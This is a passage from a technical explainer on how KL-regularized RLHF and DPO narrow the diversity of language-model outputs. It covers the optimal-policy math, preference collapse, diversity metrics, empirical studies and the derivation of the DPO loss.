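Lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises expected reward by only 0.012 but eliminates almost all the remaining variety. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

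### The odds between two responses

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this equation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to work out when the optimal policy produces varied outputs. If the reference policy gives two responses the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy depends only on the reward gap and grows exponentially with it. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same gap means that people prefer that response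 only 52.5% of the time.

If two responses have the same reward, their probabilities have the same ratio under the optimal policy as under the reference policy, at every $\beta$. In the table, the second response is 1.5 times as probable as the third in every row. Such ties are common with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every incorrect one 0. A correct answer that the reference policy rarely gives will therefore stay rare compared with the usual correct answer, whatever the value of $\beta$.

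When the better response is also the less probable one, there is a single value of $\beta$ at which the two tie:

$$\beta = \frac{r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues give an example where one response has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of −5.95. The optimal policy makes them equally probable at $\beta = 0.25/1.9 \approx 0.132$. In their simulation, the policy favoured the lower-reward response at $\beta = 0.15$ and the higher-reward one at $\beta = 0.10$, as the equation predicts. The probabilities are sensitive to $\beta$, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the higher-reward response is already 22 times as probable. With many responses, a single value of $\beta$ will not usually make them all equally probable.

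### When people disagree

The same arithmetic applies when a reward gap reflects divided opinion. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. A reward model that fits their choices exactly has a gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ between the two. Substituting this into the ratio equation gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

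Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the odds of the majority view to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference policy gives both equal probability, the odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{10}$ to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, and the trained policy gives the majority's response about 99.9999% of the time. It would reproduce the 80/20 split only at $\beta = 1$.

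The effect extends beyond opinions to word choice and problem solving. Slocum and colleagues note that when people have almost no preference between two synonyms, the optimal policy still uses one of them nearly every time. They also consider a hard geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve. The policy is trained on data where 60% of the preferred solutions used synthetic methods, which reason directly from the figure. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would try coordinates about 1.7% of the time. Ten attempts would include at least one with coordinates only 16% of the time, compared with 99% if the policy had kept the 60/40 split.

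Amplifying the majority can also be useful. If labellers disagree because some made mistakes, the majority's choice is probably the better response, and a policy that always follows it works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate among raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of preferences between assistant responses, and say that much of it is thought to be random noise. The Bradley-Terry model treats an 80/20 split the same way whether it comes from careless labelling or real differences in taste.

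In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, where the trained policy virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that it can occur even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the optimal policy to give the majority's preferred response every time. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives that response more than 99% of the time if the majority is above 70%.

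Xiao and colleagues also show that the reference policy can distort preferences when $\beta = 1$. Suppose 70% of people would rather have coffee recommended than tea, but the reference policy recommends coffee only 10% of the time. The optimal policy's odds of recommending coffee are then $\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{1}{9}$, so it recommends coffee only about 21% of the time, even though most people prefer it. To see how lopsided real reference policies are, they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, one response was far more probable than the other, although the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect this is because the responses differ in length, since a response's probability shrinks with every added token. If so, the test may exaggerate the bias. A long answer recommending tea can be much less probable than a short one recommending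 coffee even if the model recommends both drinks equally often.

Xiao and colleagues note that learned rewards are rarely on exactly the right scale, and that dividing them by $\beta$ may bring them closer to people's true preferences. In that case, a $\beta$ below 1 would exaggerate the majority less than the formula suggests.

### Forward and reverse KL

A common explanation for mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a target distribution $p$, the *reverse* divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ averages over the policy's responses, and the *forward* divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$ averages over the target's. Textbooks describe minimising the reverse divergence as mode-seeking, because the policy settles on one peak of the target. They describe minimising the forward divergence as mass-covering, because the policy spreads over all the peaks. RLHF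 uses the reverse form, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that this makes reinforcement learning methods for language models prone to collapse.

The textbook description is correct when the policy is too simple to match the target. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit a target with two separate peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve over one peak, because covering both would put probability in the empty gap between them. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve across both, because missing either would make the divergence very large. GX-Chen and colleagues reproduced this contrast, then repeated the test with a distribution in which every outcome had its own adjustable probability, and found that minimising either KL recovered both peaks.

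GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that the target of RLHF is $\pi^*$, not the reference policy. As the derivation shows, maximising the objective minimises the reverse divergence from $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ puts 99.995% of its probability on one response, a policy that matches it will be narrow whichever divergence training minimises.

Replacing the penalty with forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, changes the target itself. The optimal policy becomes

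$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with this penalty is not, in general, equivalent to minimising forward KL towards any fixed target, so the mass-covering intuition does not carry over. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio.

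In the three-response example, the forward penalty gives the first response 81% at $\beta = 0.05$ and 95% at $\beta = 0.01$, compared with 88% and 99.995% under the reverse penalty. The policy still narrows as $\beta$ falls, but much more slowly, so the choice of penalty matters. The abstract of the 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also describes the penalty as one of several things that shape the target, along with the reward, the reference policy and $\beta$.

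The mode-seeking account may still apply to language models if they cannot represent $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* explains why a narrow policy is easier to learn. A model only has to give a high probability to one token at each position to produce the same valid answer every time, but it has to balance the probabilities at every point where valid answers diverge to produce them all in the right proportions. A model that cannot do that may settle on a few valid answers.

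### Does the penalty guarantee diversity?

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write deceptive errors and another to detect them. They apply a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness to both models, and argue that this rules out mode collapse because every possible output keeps a nonzero probability.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every response that the reference policy could produce, because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is always positive. But that probability can be too small to matter. At $\beta = 0.01$, the third response in the example would appear about once in 55,000 samples, so a user would be unlikely to see it.

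*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version of this point for strategies, meaning broad ways of solving a problem. For any share below 100%, the best strategy gets at least that share once the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$. The result holds for KL and for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. For KL, the ratio equation gives the threshold directly. If the reference policy uses the best strategy half the time, a reward gap of $4.6\beta$ raises its share to 99%. If the reference policy uses it only 1% of the time, the gap has to be $9.2\beta$, which is still less than 0.1 when $\beta = 0.01$.

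Reverse KL also imposes only a small penalty for abandoning responses. A policy that gives only the first of the three responses has a divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.007, while expected reward rises by 0.05. During training, the policy's own samples also determine where the penalty acts. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which studies image generators, points out that the penalty constrains only outputs that the model still generates. Once a kind of response stops appearing in the batches, no sample directly signals that it is missing.

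A large enough $\beta$ preserves variety in the optimal policy. At $\beta = 1$, the example policy is almost as varied as the reference policy, but its expected reward rises only from 0.950 to 0.952. The formula does not determine how well this works in a real training run, which Kirk and colleagues tested by varying $\beta$.

### Annotators' taste for familiar text

If several responses receive equal reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. But people may not rate equally good responses equally. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators favour familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They base this hypothesis on psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text to be more truthful when it is easy to process.

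*Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness, to test whether people prefer typical text. It took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured each response's probability under a base model, meaning a model before any post-training. It modelled the reward as true quality, $r_{\text{true}}$, plus $\alpha$ times the log of that probability, so a positive $\alpha$ means that people reward a response for being typical. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Because the pairs were matched only on correctness, some of the measured preference may reflect other real advantages of predictable text, such as clarity.

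With the base model as the reference policy, substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponent on the reference probability is now greater than 1, which makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. For example, three equally good responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would keep those probabilities at any $\beta$ without the bias. With a mild bias of $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of the first rises to 0.66 at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 0.996 at $\beta = 0.01$. The measured values of $\alpha$ cannot be used directly in this calculation, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

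The bias is in the preference pairs, so it affects even a perfectly fitted reward model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the bias also persists as the number of comparisons grows. Zhang and colleagues' remedy leaves training unchanged. They prompt the model for several responses along with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time.

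### Narrowing during training

Training can also make a policy narrower than the optimal one. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave it a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. The optimal policy would have kept the model's initial ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with standard rewards ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Many runs with a modified reward called MARA kept producing both.

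*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation based on how training updates accumulate. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of outcome $i$, and let its advantage $a_i$ be its reward minus the policy's current average reward. When training maximises expected reward alone in very small steps, the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

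Suppose two correct answers, each worth 1, have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and wrong answers worth 0 make up the other 0.3. The average reward is 0.7, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.3. The more common answer appears in more samples, so it receives more reinforcement ($0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$) than the other ($0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$). This difference of 0.03 increases its lead, even though both answers are equally good. As the lead grows, so does the difference in reinforcement.

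The paper's equation suggests some limits to the resulting collapse, which the paper describes as inevitable. If every remaining answer has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the drift stops on average. The drift therefore depends on some worse answers remaining, and slows as they disappear. A KL penalty also changes the equation by pulling overrepresented responses back towards their reference probabilities. Ideal training would then settle at $\pi^*$, but when $\beta$ is very small the pull is weak, and a real run may end before it has much effect.

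The experiments support the basic mechanism. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region, despite a bonus for randomness. Dividing each outcome's reward by how often it appeared led the policy to cover all four. The same change helped much less on a four-dimensional grid. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies collapse on tasks with verifiable rewards and sets $\beta$ to zero, so the KL penalty cannot be the cause.

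Mistakes in implementing the penalty can also make training depart from the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examines how training code estimates the KL divergence from samples. Subtracting the log probability ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding the ratio directly to the loss instead gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect whatever the value of $\beta$. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, adds a different estimate to the loss, and that estimate's gradient is also biased. Two runs with the same reported $\beta$ may therefore be under very different constraints.

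### A narrow starting point

The reference policy may lack variety. Among equally rewarded responses, the optimal policy spreads probability no more evenly than the reference policy does, so if supervised fine-tuning has made one style dominant, no value of $\beta$ will restore the others. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the loss used in supervised fine-tuning can reduce diversity, and that the fixed templates used to format conversations restrict it further.

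This narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can leave a model less or more varied than its target text, depending on the model and the dataset, and that it can bring diversity closer to the target whether the model starts out too varied or not varied enough. Comparing an RLHF model with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of SFT and preference training. Isolating the effect of preference training requires comparing the RLHF model with the SFT model.

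## How much diversity RLHF removes

Researchers measure how much variety RLHF removes by sampling outputs from the RLHF model and from the SFT model it started from, then scoring how varied each set is. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) points out that there is no standard way to score variety, even in wording. The common measures capture different things and sometimes give conflicting results.

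### How researchers measure diversity

The simplest measures divide the number of distinct *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, by the total number. Suppose a policy summarises the beach post as "he is cycling to the beach" and then as "he is cycling to the park". Each summary has five two-word runs, and the ten include six distinct ones, so the score is 0.6. If the second summary is instead "someone plans a seaside bike ride", all ten are distinct and the score is 1, even though the two summaries mean much the same.

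*Sentence-embedding distance* is meant to measure differences in meaning. An embedding model turns each output into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. If three summaries have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and the distance is 0.3. Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from the Olmo 3 base model and its final reasoning version. The reasoning version had a higher n-gram score (0.80, up from 0.23) but a lower embedding distance (0.20, down from 0.54).

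Embeddings can also miss similarities that a reader might notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that variety in stories' emotional arcs and openings collapsed even in models trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity.

*Contradiction scores* use a classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI), which judges whether one text contradicts another, follows from it, or neither. Contradictions raise the score and entailments lower it. For example, "he is driving to the beach" contradicts "he is cycling to the beach" but entails "he is going to the beach". Variety without contradiction, such as two unrelated stories, adds little to the score. Errors can also raise the score, because if two summaries of the same text contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

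The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates the effective number of different outputs in a set. To compute it, put the similarity of every pair of the $n$ outputs into an $n \times n$ matrix, divide the matrix by $n$, and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they have an entropy like that of a probability distribution. The score is the exponential of that entropy:

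$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score ranges from 1, when all the outputs are identical, to $n$, when they are completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). For example, two outputs with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and so a score of 1.38.

The Vendi score can distinguish between sets of outputs that have the same average distance. For example, two pairs of identical outputs, with no similarity between the pairs, have an average distance of 0.67 and a Vendi score of 2. Four outputs that all have a similarity of one third to one another have the same average distance, but their Vendi score is 3.46. If the similarities come from an embedding model, though, the Vendi score fails to capture the same differences that embedding distance does. Its maximum also depends on the number of outputs, so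 comparisons need sets of equal size.

Output length affects many of these scores. Longer texts reuse common words, and *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows that the basic n-gram score falls sharply with length even when the words come from the same distribution. Its corrected score, *expectation-adjusted distinct* (EAD), divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws. For $C$ draws from a vocabulary of size $V$, the expected number is $V\left[1 - (1 - 1/V)^C\right]$. With a vocabulary of ten words, ten random draws give about 6.5 different words and twenty give about 8.8. The basic score, which divides by the number of draws, would fall from 0.65 to 0.44, but the adjusted score would be 1 in both cases.

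*Diverse, not Short* (2025) reports that most diversity metrics favour short texts, but that one used for creative writing can give long stories high scores just for their length. It therefore ranks each response only against others of the same length. Since RLHF often makes responses longer, an uncorrected comparison with the SFT model could understate or overstate the loss of diversity, depending on the metric.

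These measures also do not account for quality, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only outputs above a quality threshold.

### Early reports and a correction

Much of the early discussion of mode collapse in language models came from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher who writes as janus. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that the question had no single answer, often giving one token more than 99% probability. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

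Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, did not restore the missing variety. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. Changing part of a reply did not always help either. In one test, janus inserted a sentence saying that some people naively mistake shadows for substance, but the model still ended the reply with exactly the same sentence as before.

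janus blamed RLHF in the post's original title, but later learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had used a different method with the same human feedback data. OpenAI then described that method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top rating. The observations therefore show that supervised fine-tuning on highly rated text can make a model's outputs extremely similar, but they are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

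A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported early experiments in which text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than RLHF models. In some cases, the RLHF models gave more varied outputs than base models.

In the correction, janus still maintained that RLHF can also cause collapse, and gave two examples. One was the overoptimised summariser from Stiennon and colleagues. The other was Paul Christiano's anecdote about an OpenAI model that researchers had accidentally overoptimised for positive sentiment. Its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Both are cases of extreme optimisation, so they do not show how much variety ordinary RLHF removes.

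### A controlled comparison

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues carried out the first controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using the data from Stiennon and colleagues, and compared three policies: the SFT model, the same model after PPO with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$, and best-of-16 sampling, where the reward model picks the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model.

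They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured diversity with EAD, sentence-embedding distance and a contradiction score. For per-input diversity, they scored each group of 16 and averaged the results. For across-input diversity, they took one summary of each post and scored all 500 together.

Per-input diversity was much lower after PPO than after SFT when measured by EAD and embedding distance, but not meaningfully different when measured by the contradiction score. Across-input diversity also fell, but only slightly.

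Kirk and colleagues ran similar experiments with Meta's OPT models, training on subsets of the data. The table gives their results for the smallest and largest sizes. Higher numbers mean more diversity, and the contradiction score can be negative.

| | Per-input, SFT | Per-input, PPO | Across-input, SFT | Across-input, best-of-n | Across-input, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters: EAD | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
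| Embedding distance | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Contradiction | 0.26 | −1.08 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 6.7 billion parameters: EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

In the OPT runs, all three per-input diversity scores fell sharply at every model size. The 125-million-parameter reward model ranked 48.2% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing, yet PPO at that size removed most of the per-input diversity. This suggests that the loss of diversity does not depend on the reward model having learned what people prefer.

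The evidence that RLHF reduces diversity across inputs is weaker. Kirk and colleagues describe their LLaMA result as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF can make a model's responses to different prompts more alike. But in the largest OPT model, PPO and SFT had the same across-input scores on all three measures.

Best-of-16 helps to separate the effect of the reward model from that of PPO. With LLaMA, its across-input diversity was similar to or higher than the SFT model's on EAD and embedding distance, so selecting summaries with the reward model is not enough to explain the drop after PPO. However, PPO may also have moved the policy further. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats from the SFT model by the formula Gao and colleagues used, and PPO's is usually much larger. Kirk and colleagues also did not report per-input diversity for best-of-16, so the comparison does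 not show how selection alone affects per-input diversity, where the loss after PPO was larger.

### A larger KL penalty did not help

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA summarisers with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that higher values gave lower per-input diversity and generally worse summaries. In theory, a larger $\beta$ should preserve more of the SFT model's variety by keeping the policy closer to that model.

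The formula for the optimal policy is still correct, but these results suggest that the trained policies were not close to that optimum. Kirk and colleagues did not identify the cause. The misplaced penalty that Shah and colleagues warned about is an unlikely explanation, because Kirk and colleagues describe subtracting the penalty from the reward. Their sweep covers one model and one task, so a larger penalty could still help elsewhere, but it does show that raising $\beta$ does not reliably restore diversity in practice.

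### Instruction following and length

RLHF reduced diversity in summarisation, but Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between models in their initial tests on instruction following. They suspected that the measures were at fault. The measures work best on short outputs, such as a single sentence, and responses to instructions are usually much longer. RLHF models also tend to write longer responses than other models, which confounds the comparison. This result is therefore weak evidence that RLHF preserves diversity in instruction following.

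### What RLHF gained in generalisation

Kirk and colleagues also tested each method on unfamiliar inputs. For summarisation, they trained the models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, and GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with reference summaries. Best-of-16 did best on both kinds of text, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three did worse on news by similar amounts.

The reward model ranked 75.8% of pairs correctly on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries. Kirk and colleagues concluded that it may have lost no real accuracy, because people agree with one another less often about the news summaries, which lowers the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. But they tested it on text from a different source, not on summaries from a policy optimised against it. Their result is therefore compatible with the sharp drop that Dai and colleagues found on responses that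 reinforcement learning had pushed away from the reward model's data.

For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used existing AlpacaFarm models. On AlpacaEval, a moderately different set of instructions, all the methods lost about the same amount of performance. On a harder set of multi-step instructions, RLHF generalised much better than SFT. One such instruction was to summarise the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today.

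The advantage on news articles is less certain. Kirk and colleagues had people check 25 inputs from each test set. Against the reference news summaries, GPT-4 gave the PPO model a win rate of 24% and the SFT model 8%, but the human labellers gave both 30%. The sample is small, but GPT-4 may have favoured something in the PPO summaries that people did not.

Kirk and colleagues describe the overall result as a trade-off between generalisation and diversity. They do not know how much of it is unavoidable, but suspect that better methods could improve the trade-off.

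### Which stage removes which kind of diversity

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues examined each step of post-training. They trained a series of models in a controlled setup and compared them with some open-weight models. They distinguished diversity in next-token predictions from diversity in complete outputs.

Token-level diversity can differ from diversity across outputs. A model might start a story with "Cats" or "Dogs" with equal probability and then have only one way to continue each. Nearly every token is then fully predictable, so token-level diversity is low, yet the model produces two quite different stories. Another model might spread probability over many wordings at every step and still produce the same story each time. The token probabilities above 99% that janus reported are evidence about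 token-level diversity, whereas most of Kirk and colleagues' measures concern diversity across outputs.

O'Mahony and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect these two kinds of diversity differently. According to Karouzos and colleagues, that work attributes the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step. Karouzos and colleagues also compared Olmo 3 checkpoints and found that the training stage at which diversity is lost also varies with the training data.

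*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five open models on story writing, so it measured the combined effect of all the tuning stages. The tuned versions scored lower on every per-prompt diversity measure, and using the model's chat format usually lowered the scores further. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training. It reports that models trained on human or AI preferences had less conceptual diversity than their base or instruction-tuned counterparts, and that no model came close to the variety found among people.

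### Sameness across deployed models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Hivemind* that finished models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. They asked more than 70 models 100 such questions, sampling 50 responses per question from each model. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8. Average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

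These figures do not show how much of the sameness comes from RLHF, because developers mix several training methods and often do not disclose the details. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear and suggest that shared data or synthetic text from other models may contribute.

The size of the effect is also disputed. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, though a revised version of their paper says this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter comparison, pairing responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, at least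 61% of same-prompt pairs were above 0.8, so some excess similarity remains.

The same problem affects Vendi scores based on these similarities. If sixteen responses express sixteen different ideas but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, their Vendi score is only about 3.9.

Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the content of 750 metaphors about time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and found that 80.5% compared time to a river. People have used the same metaphor since Heraclitus, however, and neither team had a human baseline to show whether the models overuse it. Schaeffer's team tried to collect one through crowdsourcing, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

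Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. With this prompt, the number of independent directions in which one model's responses varied, measured using embeddings, rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of distinct ideas, which they measured by labelling the text, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant.

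## The DPO objective and the case that it avoids both failures

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy under the RLHF objective, which gives each response's probability in terms of its reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of probabilities. This turns a loss for training a reward model into a loss for training the policy.

### Deriving the loss

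The optimal policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking the log of both sides gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is the optimal policy's implicit reward, $\hat r^*(x,y)$ for short. The second is impractical to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. However, it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels $\beta \log Z(x)$ and leaves

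$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r^*(x,y_w) - \hat r^*(x,y_l)\big).$$

If $r$ is people's true reward, $\pi^*$ is the policy that training should find. DPO puts the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

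where $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of the policy being trained.

The DPO loss is the loss that RLHF uses to train its explicit reward model, with the implicit reward in place of that model's score. This is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

The substitution does not limit which preferences the method can express. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, if the reference policy gives every response some probability, subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ turns any reward function into an implicit reward with the same predicted preferences and the same optimal policy.

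### The loss and gradient for one pair

Suppose a labeller prefers the fuller of the two beach summaries, and training has changed their log probabilities as follows.

| | Fuller summary (preferred) | Shorter summary (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability under the reference policy | −40 | −28 |
| Log probability under the policy in training | −38 | −29 |
| Log of the ratio | 2 | −1 |
| Implicit reward at $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.2 | −0.1 |

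The implicit rewards differ by 0.3, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$ and the loss is $-\log 0.57 \approx 0.55$. Before training, both log ratios were zero and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss has fallen even though the policy still makes the shorter summary about 8,100 times as probable as the fuller one, because DPO measures each response against its own starting probability.

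The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A training step pushes the preferred response's log probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$ weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.43 in the example. It would be 0.95 if the implicit reward favoured the rejected response by 3 points, and 0.05 if it favoured the preferred response by 3 points. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

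Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters by testing unlikelihood training, which raises the log probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weighting. A log probability can fall without limit, so this method can keep lowering the probability of a response that is already very unlikely. On the summarisation task, the resulting model wrote long strings of the word "when".

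The weighting does not determine the absolute probabilities, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. If both log probabilities in the example were 10 lower, at −48 and −39, the loss would still be 0.55. The lost probability would have gone to other responses, which do not appear in this pair's loss.

### Other DPO-type objectives

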